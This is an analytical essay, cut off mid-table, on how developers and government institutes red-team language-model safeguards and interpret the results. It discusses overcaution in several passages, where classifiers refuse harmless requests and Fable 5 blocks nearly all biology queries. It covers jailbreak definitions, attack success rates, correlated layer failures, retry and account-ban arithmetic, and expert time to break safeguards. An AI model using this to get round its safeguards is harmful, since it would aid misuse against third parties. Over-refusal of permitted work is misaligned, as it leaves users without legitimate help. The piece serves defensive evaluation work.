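# How the Safeguards of Language Models Are Tested Against Attack, and What the Results Prove

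## What safeguards are and what a test of them is meant to show

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. The most capable models now write software, help plan laboratory work and find security flaws. These skills are useful to almost everyone, but they can also help the few people who want to do serious harm. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from giving harmful help. They test these safeguards by attacking them or paying others to do so, and publish the results when they release the model. Most of these tests concern biological weapons, chemical weapons and attacks on computer systems.

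Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divides safeguards into three kinds in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards stop people who already have access to the system from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards stop people who would seek such behaviour from getting access at all. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two kinds working as new attacks appear. Protecting the model itself from theft is a separate matter.

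### The path of one harmful request

Suppose a user with little laboratory training asks a chatbot for help with a step in growing a dangerous pathogen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describe the safeguards that such a request now meets. A system card is a safety document that accompanies a model's release.

The earliest safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer rewards the model during training for declining harmful requests. This stops people who ask directly, but it is less effective against people who have learned to word their requests to get around it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's models, describes refusal training as the first line of defence but not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse.

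The next safeguard is an input classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that scores the prompt against a policy. It can block an openly harmful prompt regardless of how the main model would have answered. But because it scores only the prompt, it may miss a harmful request phrased in innocent-looking words.

While the main model generates an answer, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which another classifier can read directly. The simplest such classifier, a linear probe, is little more than a weighted sum. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reports that a probe on a mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with some 8 billion for a small separate classifier. A probe needs so little computation that a developer can screen every conversation.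 In a month's trial on live traffic, the paper's probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges on to a larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. In higher-risk settings, OpenAI uses activation classifiers to pause an answer partway through while a second check runs, and the user doesn't see the rest if that check confirms harm.

An output classifier reads the model's answer and can catch harmful content that nothing in the prompt suggested. It is weak against text that looks harmless by itself, so Cunningham and colleagues tried replacing separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. Testers found 2 serious breaks in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. The new rate is about half the old one, though the ratio is rough because the new classifier had only two breaks.

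If an answer gets past all of this, the developer still has a record of the exchange. Automated systems, and sometimes staff, review accounts that repeatedly set off alarms. They cannot take back text that the user already has, but they can notice when one person keeps returning with pieces of the same project. OpenAI may then restrict the account, move it to stricter settings or ban it. The company's case for its biological safeguards relies on this last stage. OpenAI assumes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer. A test that allows testers to continue after hundreds of blocked attempts does not measure this part of the defence.

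It is tempting to multiply the layers together. If two layers each let through one attack in ten, and their failures have nothing to do with each other, the pair lets through one in a hundred. For two layers that see the same prompts and let through shares p₁ and p₂, the share that passes both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. With ρ at 0.5, the one in a hundred becomes 5.5 in a hundred. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around small, older models and found that the failures were indeed not independent. Estimates that they built up from single layers came out too low. Developers know about the problem: OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make their failures less alike, and Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and an external classifier overlap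 less in their judgements than two external classifiers do.

### The terms of a test

A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak works for one request or a small group of them. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that gets a model to answer most harmful requests in a domain, though the threshold differs between tests. Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's agreement, to find its weaknesses. A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report.

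Every such exercise assumes a threat model, which is a description of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill and money they have. OpenAI uses more than one. For biological threats, the attacker is a novice trying to create a known pathogen at the capability level OpenAI labels "High", and an expert trying to create a new one at "Critical". Safeguards that hinder the novice may do little to stop the expert.

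The most common measure in the field is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, on which an attack gets a harmful answer. The rate can differ greatly depending on which is counted. If testers make ten attempts at each of ten requests, and exactly one attempt per request works, the rate is 10 percent by attempts and 100 percent by requests. A patient attacker cares about the second figure, so in one of its automated tests OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt the attacker is allowed.

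Whether a harmful answer matters also depends on uplift, which is how much further a model's help takes an attacker than the tools already available. The AI Safety Institute, as AISI was called until 2025, named internet search as one such tool to compare against. This baseline changes as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would give an attacker no uplift today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

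### What a model can do and what a user can get

A capability test measures what a model can do without safeguards, while a safeguard test measures whether someone can use that ability through the product on sale. A refusal spoils a capability test, but it is the result the developer hopes for in a safeguard test.

GPT-6 Astra's test results show how a model's refusals can be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. The model scored 63 percent on 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on knowledge behind biological threats, below the expert baseline of 80 percent. But it had declined to answer many of them. When OpenAI counted refusals and partial answers as correct, the score rose to 90 percent. The 63 percent therefore doesn't measure what the model knows, and the 90 percent is only an upper bound, because nobody knows how many of those questions the model would have got right.

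Anthropic separates capability tests from safeguard tests by releasing one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, have identical weights (the numbers that training fixes) and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic ran its cyber capability tests on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off, and the model wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 trials against an older version of the Firefox browser with some of its defences removed. The company gives no such score for Fable 5.1, whose classifiers fired throughout the capability tests and redirected the work to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A full bypass of Fable 5.1's safeguards would therefore give an attacker roughly the capability that Mythos 5.1 has beyond Opus 4.8, and the safeguard tests measure how hard that extra capability is to get.

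### Why success and failure do not weigh the same

A single technique that bypasses the safeguards disproves the claim that none exists. No number of failed attempts can prove the claim, because the possible prompts are practically endless and the next one may succeed. Failed attempts do make it less likely that an easy bypass exists, by an amount that depends on the statistics and on who was trying.

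Cunningham and colleagues asked bounty participants to attack an intermediate version of their system. The participants sent 569,000 queries but found no single jailbreak that produced answers to all eight target questions nearly as detailed as an unguarded model's. But according to a footnote, expert red teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

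Few developers make the strong claim. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and aims to make them hard to discover. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* likewise treats red teaming as a way to estimate how much effort an attacker needs. A finite test can supply such an estimate, as long as readers know what went into it.

### Five things that any result depends on

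The first thing to establish is which version was tested, including the safeguards and standing instructions used with the model. OpenAI's headline jailbreak scores for GPT-6 Astra cover the model without its production classifiers, while its red teaming attacked the model and safeguards together. Standing instructions also affect the results. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67 percent of harmful requests without such instructions, and to 99.53 percent with those used in the company's chat product.

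Testers can have better or worse access than a real attacker. OpenAI's outside testers could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, and many of its own testers could read the model's private reasoning and the internal policies. If testers with this help fail to break the system, that is stronger evidence for the safeguards than a failure from an ordinary account, while a successful attack is somewhat less alarming because real attackers would have to manage without the help.

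Effort and skill are hard to measure on one scale, and nobody has a way to convert between the figures that testers report. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1. Testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. OpenAI says one part of its automated testing used 200,000 hours of computing on a standard chip. The length of a test still matters, because the one serious break of the *Constitutional Classifiers++* system took 30 hours to find, and a tester who stopped after 20 would have missed it.

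Whether a result counts as a break depends on which harms the safeguards are meant to prevent. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that each consisted of requests that its policy permits. Four of the sessions ended in a working exploit, but only after a second, weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic's conclusion is defensible, though it also wrote the policy. OpenAI's threat model explicitly includes harmful projects that a user assembles from permissible pieces, so a reviewer using that model might have counted some of the 11 as breaks.

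Finally, a test needs a criterion of success. Cunningham and colleagues called a break "high-risk" if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Their strongest claim covered only attacks that got answers to all eight. In 1,700 hours, testers found one high-risk break in the final system and none that got answers to all eight questions, so it is fair to say both that they broke it and that they found no universal jailbreak.

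Changing one item in a test's design can reverse its result, as an invented example shows. A company gives ten skilled testers with ordinary accounts 200 hours to attack a finished chatbot with every safeguard on. To succeed, they must find one technique that gets full answers to all ten harmful chemistry requests on a list. Their best technique gets seven, so the company announces that testers found no universal jailbreak. If the criterion had been six answers instead of ten, the company would have had to announce, from the same transcripts, that testers found one.

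Any of the other items could also have changed the result. With the output classifier off, the technique might have drawn answers to all ten requests. If the testers had seen which layer was stopping the last three, they might have fixed the technique in an afternoon, and with another 50 hours they might have fixed it without that information. If the company had left those three requests out as too minor to test, the technique would have succeeded on all seven that remained.

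### The cost of blocking too much

A chatbot that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, but it is useless. A robustness figure therefore means little unless we also know how often the same version, at the same settings, refuses harmless requests.

Some over-blocking is deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers with a "safety margin", blocking some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. When the company launched Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, it blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a weaker model. SecurityWeek reported early data in which at least 95 percent of sessions never triggered such a fallback, but that figure covers all users. For a biologist, nearly every query was affected. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent,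 mostly on everyday health and educational questions, but the model remained unusable for professional biology research. The company defends the broad block at launch by saying that the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months.

This trade-off also appears in test scores. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9 percent of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7 percent of harmless requests, up from 1 percent. OpenAI warns that some of the higher robustness scores for GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family, may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

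Extra layers can make a system refuse more harmless prompts, since each layer adds its own mistakes. Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven-layer stack refused 83 percent of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60 percent predicted from figures for the single layers. A better classifier can block more attacks while refusing fewer harmless prompts. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation cut jailbreak success from 86 percent to 4.4 percent but refused an extra 0.38 percent of harmless queries. Its successor reduced those extra refusals to 0.05 percent, and testers found serious breaks in it less often.

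## How universal jailbreaks are told from narrow ones, and why it matters

Anthropic expects people to find many minor jailbreaks of its models, along with some harmful ones that work only for particular requests. It is most worried about universal jailbreaks. OpenAI and AISI also single these out, but the field has no agreed definition of them, so "we found no universal jailbreak" can be a strong claim or a fairly weak one.

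### What "universal" has meant

In 2023, "universal" described a piece of text. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a paper from that year, showed that adding a single string of characters to many different harmful prompts could get a model to answer them. The string was universal because it worked across prompts, and transferable because it also worked on models other than the ones used to develop it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) was still wondering in June 2026 whether Anthropic had ever dealt with this class of attack.

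The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses "universal" in much the same way. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (CNAS, 2026) calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text draws prohibited answers to many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains. Its example is a prompt from ChatGPT's early days that users could attach to almost any question, whether about weapons, hacking or sex.

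Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes a universal jailbreak as "a generalized technique that reliably elicits policy-violating responses" whatever the prompt. The technique can be a fixed text or a method for writing a different prompt for each question. Nobody can test a technique on every possible prompt, so Anthropic gives participants a fixed set of harmful biology questions and grades the answers for detail and accuracy. Its first bounty on the classifiers had ten questions, and later tests had eight. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it got sufficiently detailed answers to all of them.

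FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, uses a less strict definition. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one domain, such as chemical weapons.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* defines a universal jailbreak of the model's cyber safeguards as a method that bypasses them very broadly, "unblocking a wide range of cyber capabilities". Anthropic gave no number to define "wide", so two people could agree on exactly what a jailbreak did and still disagree about whether the range was wide.

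In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at AISI, defines universality by what the attacker is trying to do. His team calls a jailbreak universal if it lets a user carry out a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model. A technique that gets a model to say something toxic once doesn't qualify. This definition is the closest to why universality matters, but it is also the hardest to turn into a score, since someone has to decide which exchanges the process needs.

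### How much the threshold changes the result

Suppose a technique works on a random 90 percent of harmful chemistry requests, which most people would call a very broad jailbreak. If testers try it once on each of eight questions, it has a 43 percent chance (0.9⁸) of getting all eight answered. With ten questions, the chance of getting them all falls to 35 percent. FAR.AI's threshold requires only eight answers out of ten, and the technique has a 93 percent chance of getting at least that many. The same technique would therefore usually fail an all-or-nothing test but nearly always pass FAR.AI's.

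In practice the gap is smaller, because testers don't stop after one attempt. They adjust the technique until it works on the last remaining question or they run out of time. An all-or-nothing criterion therefore partly measures how long testers keep trying.

A perfect score on a short list of questions is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the eight questions were a random sample of the domain, a technique that works on only 69 percent of the domain would still succeed on all eight about one time in twenty. Developers instead choose the questions they think matter most. This makes the test more relevant, but it means nobody can tell from the score what share of all harmful requests the technique would unlock.

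The definitions also differ on whether the answers have to be good. A string that makes a model willing to discuss anything is universal by the CNAS definition, even if the model then writes nonsense. Such a string would earn no credit in Anthropic's bounty or from Davies, who wants the information to be accurate.

### Why ten answers are harder to get than one

Universal jailbreaks are arguably the most worrying kind, because serious harm usually takes many correct answers. Someone with little training who wanted to grow a dangerous pathogen would need help with a long series of steps, and a mistake at any of them could ruin the project.

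Say the project needs ten answers, and each attempt at a question succeeds with probability p. If the attacker makes up to k attempts at each question, and every attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance of getting all ten answers is

(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)¹⁰.

With p at 60 percent and one attempt per question, the attacker gets all ten answers only 0.6 percent of the time. With three attempts per question, the chance of getting each answer rises to 93.6 percent and the chance of getting all ten to about 52 percent. The table gives the chance of getting all ten for other values.

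| Success per attempt | One attempt per question | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0006% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 17% | 52% |
| 80% | 11% | 66% | 92% |
| 95% | 60% | 98% | 99.9% |

With one attempt per question, a jailbreak that works 95 percent of the time completes the project about a hundred times as often as one that works 60 percent of the time. So a safeguard can let through more than half of all attempts and still stop nearly every project, but most of that protection disappears if attackers can keep trying.

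The independence assumption matters a great deal here. One jailbreak might always work on six of the ten questions and never on the other four. Its average success rate is 60 percent, but no number of retries will produce the full set. Another might get past the safeguards in 60 percent of conversations and then get every answer the attacker wants. Its average is also 60 percent, and so is its chance of completing the project in a single conversation. Testers can therefore learn little from an attack success rate of 60 percent about whether a jailbreak is universal. They have to record which questions the model answered under each technique, and whether it answered them in the same conversation.

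Retries also help only if the attacker can recognise a failure. A refusal is obvious, but a novice might not notice an error in a confident answer until the experiment fails. If all the failures were of this kind, three attempts per question would be little better than one, because the attacker wouldn't know which answer to keep.

The formula leaves out account bans too. Suppose each attempt succeeds 60 percent of the time and the attacker needs ten answers. With unlimited retries, the attacker would eventually get all ten. If the account is banned at the third failed attempt, the chance of getting all ten before the ban is about 8 percent. If the ban comes at the fifth failure, the chance is about 28 percent.

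Bans are less effective if the attacker can open new accounts and keep the answers already collected. At a 60 percent success rate, getting ten answers takes about 17 attempts on average, and about seven of them fail. If the developer bans an account after three failures, the attacker would lose about two accounts. That is a serious obstacle only if accounts are hard to get or the developer can link them to the same person.

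A reliable jailbreak also gives the developer few failures to notice. An attacker whose jailbreak works on 95 percent of attempts gets all ten answers before a third failure 98 percent of the time. To stop such an attacker, the developer has to detect the successful attempts. Anthropic says its monitoring of Fable 5 is meant to do this. The monitoring requires the company to keep customer data for 30 days so that staff can investigate jailbreaks.

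### Objections to the ten-answer argument

An attacker can use more than one technique. If one jailbreak gets the first six answers and another gets the last four, neither is universal by the all-ten standard, but together they provide all ten answers the attacker needs. This takes more work for one person with one account, who has to find each technique separately and leaves a record of blocked attempts with each search. It takes less when people share what they find, because the attacker can then collect narrow jailbreaks that others spent time and had accounts banned to find.

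Developers could answer much of this objection by reporting how many questions testers got the model to answer by any means. Results usually describe the best single technique instead. If testers needed a different technique for each of eight questions, a company could truthfully say that they had found no universal jailbreak, even though they had all eight answers.

Another objection is that a single answer can do enough harm. This is more persuasive for cyberattacks than for biology. A novice is unlikely to build a working biological weapon from one answer, but a skilled hacker might need only one unknown flaw in a widely used program. Answers are also harder to count when the model works as an agent, carrying out many steps after a single request. One successful bypass at the start could then achieve as much as ten separate ones, unless the classifiers catch a later step. CNAS therefore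 rates a jailbreak's "depth" separately from its universality. A jailbreak that works for a single exchange gets a lower depth rating than one that keeps working through a long agentic task.

The developer often chooses the questions as well. In its bounty, Anthropic writes the list, judges the answers by its "sole criteria and discretion" and forbids participants from disclosing the questions. Outsiders can't check whether the list includes the steps an attacker would find hardest, or whether the grading is too strict. Established testers complain about this too. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these developers before release. He and his co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to reports but contest their severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

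Keeping the questions secret is reasonable, because a published list would show attackers which information a company's experts consider most important. But an independent body could still write or review the list without making it public. FAR.AI's leaderboard provides some of this independence, because it tests four models under identical conditions and no developer sets the terms for its own product.

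### Jailbreaks that only reach the safety margin

Some bypasses of a classifier don't get anything harmful out of the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains this with a diagram in which requests range from clearly benign to clearly harmful. The safety margin is the range between the classifier's boundary and the requests that could do harm. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

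The company then sorts jailbreaks by how far past the boundary they get. A minor jailbreak unlocks something in the safety margin, or sometimes an ambiguous request just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific behaviour that the safeguards exist to stop, and Anthropic usually rates its severity as low to moderate because the attacker can do little else with it. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

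This sorting depends on where Anthropic thinks the harm begins. In July 2026 Anthropic published the categories that Fable 5's cyber classifiers use. The classifiers are meant to block everything "prohibited", such as ransomware and sabotage of power systems. They are also meant to block "high-risk dual use", which includes writing exploits and other work that security professionals do every day, until the company has better ways to check who is asking. "Low-risk dual use" overlaps considerably with the safety margin, and the classifiers block a large fraction of it. They aren't meant to block benign work such as debugging and installing patches, though they sometimes do.

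Finding software flaws can fall into either dual-use category. It is low-risk if other widely available models or tools could find the same flaw, and high-risk if they couldn't. A classifier may therefore have to judge a request to inspect code before anyone knows what kind of flaw the code contains. People can also agree on what a model did but disagree about how serious it was. For example, a jailbreak led to Fable 5's withdrawal in June 2026. Anthropic called the jailbreak minor because weaker models could find the same flaws, but US officials thought it serious enough to restrict the model.

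Jailbreak counts are harder to interpret when a classifier blocks a wide margin of harmless requests. There are more ways to get past it without doing any harm, so a cautious developer may receive more reports than a careless one. With a narrower margin, a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the boundary ends up closer to dual-use material. This happened when Anthropic narrowed its margin for biology in August, although it kept blocking dual-use requests and some that were very likely benign.

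### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

A jailbreak's danger also depends on how hard it is to use and how many people know about it. Anthropic's July 2026 post included an early draft of a scale that accounts for both, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which the company is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. CJS resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Under the draft, a rater scores each jailbreak on four axes.

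| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single software flaw | Many different tasks |
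| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization involve different kinds of skill. Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, so a jailbreak that helps experts scores higher than one that helps only novices. A jailbreak scores lower if the model gives many wrong answers and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the right ones. Ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak might be very useful to an expert hacker but require expert prompting.

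The rater adds up the four scores to get a level from 0 to 4: informational, low, medium, high or critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) reports that a public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets a 4, while a jailbreak that produces an attack found in common tutorials gets a 0.

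Universality, called breadth on this scale, is only one of the four axes. A universal jailbreak that is hard to use and known only to one trusted tester can score lower than a narrower one that anyone can copy from a website. This makes sense for a company or government deciding how urgently to respond. But the scale is a poor measure of how well a model resisted a red team, because professional testers normally keep their techniques secret, which lowers the score.

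The scale also doesn't transfer easily to biology. Jailbreaks get its highest marks for capability gain when they help experts, while one of OpenAI's main biological threat models concerns a novice. A biological version would have to give much more weight to how far a jailbreak helps novices.

The rater can raise the level given by the addition but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a single output serious enough to demand a response, such as a new and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software; a jailbreak that developers can't fix soon; and a jailbreak that becomes materially worse when combined with others that remain open. The draft therefore lets the rater account for a single serious output or a chain of narrow jailbreaks, but doesn't require it.

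The floor prevents a developer from arguing a rating down after adding up the scores, but it doesn't prevent the scores themselves from being low. The rule about zero capability gain is especially important here, because showing that existing tools do the same thing ends the rating at once. Anthropic's main argument in the dispute over Fable 5 was that existing tools did the same thing.

### When the baseline moves

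A jailbreak's severity on the CJS scale can change only because the baseline has moved. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, an old software flaw that every scanner now detects. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021 rates as more severe, while the same jailbreak today is CJS-0 because it provides no capability gain.

The baseline may have moved again in September 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI that can build complete exploits without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in the Anthropic team's simulations. Jailbreaking Fable 5 should now add less capability wherever GLM-5.3 can do the same work as a jailbroken Fable 5.

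That is reasonable if the aim is to decide which jailbreak to fix first, since fixing one does less good when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But a falling score doesn't mean that anyone is safer. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do. Those weak safeguards would also lower the ratings of other companies' jailbreaks, even though the overall danger had increased.

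### Rival scales and criticism

Four days before Anthropic first outlined its axes, CNAS proposed a different set for the US government to use: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. "Unlocks" means how dangerous the content is, including whether people could already get it elsewhere, and "diffusion" means how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. These two resemble Anthropic's capability gain and discoverability. Anthropic has no separate axis for depth, which seems like a real omission now that so much hacking with language models involves long agentic tasks. CNAS would also have government agencies reproduce each jailbreak and test it on other companies' models, so that they wouldn't rely only on the developer's own assessment.

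*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article, criticises Anthropic's axes for ignoring where the model is used. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. The article argues that CVSS has a similar weakness, and that security teams who relied on its scores alone often fixed the wrong flaws first.

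This criticism is strongest when the danger is to the company running the model. It is weaker when someone wants to use a chatbot to attack a third party, because the attacker can choose which product to jailbreak and supply their own tools and targets. Evaluators rating this kind of misuse can reasonably assume the most capable setting an attacker could access.

Resilient Cyber's other complaint is that the companies whose models are being rated would control the scale. It would prefer an independent standards group such as OWASP, which already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. So far the work has stayed within the industry. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by large AI developers, had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. Its criteria include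 capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to three of Anthropic's four axes. A scale run by the Forum would no longer depend on one company's judgement, but developers would still be rating jailbreaks of their own models.

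## Expert red teaming by laboratories and government institutes

Severity scales rate jailbreaks that have already been found. Developers also need to know how hard a jailbreak is to find, and the most direct way to learn this is to ask a few experts to look for one. AISI does this for several large developers, specialist firms do it under contract, and developers attack their own models. The usual measure is expert time, which is how long a skilled tester works before finding a universal jailbreak.

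### How a small team tests a safeguard

The developer gives the team a model with its safeguards on, ideally in the exact form that customers will get. Sometimes the team gets a stand-in, such as an older model with nearly the same safeguards.

Testers also need harmful requests to try. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, staff pose as attackers and try to extract answers that break the company's own policies, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Testing a model that works as an agent requires tasks as well as questions. For the tests of Fable 5 in 2026, Anthropic wrote a set of hacking tasks, such as exploiting software flaws, building ransomware and breaking into a target system. Some needed only a few actions and others a long series. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that if a tester failed,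 the reason was probably the safeguards rather than the model's lack of ability.

Then the team attacks. It makes sense to begin with public jailbreaks, which take almost no effort to try, and to invent new ones only if those fail. The work ends when the team finds a jailbreak that meets the criterion or when the agreed time runs out. If time runs out first, the test gives only a lower bound on how long this team would need to find one.

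AISI counts a technique as a strong universal jailbreak only if it extracts forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would provide it. This excludes techniques that get a model to talk freely but make its answers worse. Measuring effort in expert hours leaves out computing time, so an attack that runs unattended all night can appear to take little effort.

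### What AISI has found

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it had tested, though the time this took varied greatly.

The institute compared two unnamed models, released six months apart, in tests of biological misuse. For the earlier model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public, and the attack then succeeded 98 percent of the time. For the later model, an expert needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to develop a new attack, which succeeded 89 percent of the time. These success rates measure only how often the models complied. The institute notes that they don't show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

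The institute made three other comparisons, this time using the stricter criterion that includes accuracy.

| What differed | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Company, for biological misuse | 30 minutes | About ten times as long |
| Type of request, on one model | 10 minutes for a request outside biology | 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Access to the model | 20 minutes for a model with public weights | 5 hours for a well-defended model with private weights |

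The gap between types of request matters most to anyone reading a company's safety claims. The same model, with the same refusal training, took 30 times as long to break for biology as for another kind of harm. AISI offers two reasons. Some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, may cover only one category of request. Biological misuse is also harder to confuse with harmless requests than some other categories are, so a company can block it more aggressively without annoying as many customers. A time measured for biology is therefore a poor guide to how long fraud or hacking requests would take. Safeguards can also miss requests within a category they cover, and AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

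Models with public weights are harder to protect because anyone can run them on their own computers. Users can switch off any monitoring and remove the refusal training for little money, and the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

AISI found little sign that more capable models are harder to fool. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how often attacks on them succeeded. The two were only weakly related, with an R² of 0.097, so differences in GPQA scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in attack success rates. The attacks came from a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, so this result doesn't measure expert time.

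AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. The weak correlation between capability and robustness suggests that capability alone doesn't make a model robust, but it can't show that effort does. The evidence for effort is AISI's experience of testing different companies' systems, and that the strongest results come from the category where companies have worked hardest.

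### What the number of hours means

A successful attack by a red team puts an upper bound on the effort an attacker needs. If an expert found a universal jailbreak in seven hours, seven hours is enough for someone with the same skill, knowledge, access and luck. The expert may have missed a quicker method, so the true minimum could be much lower.

The bound doesn't apply to people with less skill. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one, which is plausible, but AISI didn't measure this. A novice might also need no skill if somebody else publishes a working attack. The 10 minutes for the earlier model in AISI's comparison didn't include the work of discovering the public weakness, so the 40-fold increase partly compares copying an attack with inventing one.

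That is still a fair comparison from an attacker's point of view, since attackers can copy too. But copying means that the time needed to jailbreak a model can drop suddenly. If someone had published the seven-hour attack, the next person might have needed only minutes, at least until the developer fixed the vulnerability.

Luck is another problem, because each of the two times appears to come from a single search. Suppose an expert has the same chance of success in every hour of searching. The time to success then follows an exponential distribution, and a single observed time t gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the true average of about 0.27t to 39.5t. For an observed time of seven hours, the interval is about 2 to 277 hours.

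The ratio between the two models' times is just as uncertain. Under the same assumption, the interval runs from the observed ratio divided by 39 to that ratio multiplied by 39. Seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes, so the true ratio could be as low as 1.1 or as high as about 1,600. This interval is probably too wide, because experts learn as they go and their search times likely vary less than assumed. It also doesn't account for public attacks having broken one model while the other required a new attack. The later model was very likely harder to break, but I wouldn't put much weight on the number 40.

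A May 2026 report put the expert time for an OpenAI model at roughly six hours. That is slightly less than for the later model in AISI's comparison, so expert time doesn't seem to have kept growing 40-fold every six months. However, the two figures may come from tests of different difficulty, and neither is precise enough to show a decline.

The UK AI Security Institute argues that even if experts can always break safeguards eventually, the safeguards give defenders time to prepare. Any given capability gets cheaper to build each year, so sooner or later somebody will offer it without good safeguards. Strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used systems delay the point at which malicious use becomes cheap and common. I find this convincing as an argument for having safeguards, but one that takes an expert seven hours to break delays that expert by less than a day. The longer delay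 the institute has in mind depends on most attackers not being experts, and on the experts not sharing what they find.

### How testers attacked Fable 5 before its release

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a system card that describes several attempts to break the model's cyber safeguards. The company expected its classifiers to withstand several days of non-stop attacks by leading experts, but did not expect them to be perfect. It promised to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public.

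| Testers | Target | Reported effort | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5's final cyber safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, and sometimes several malicious steps by an agent |
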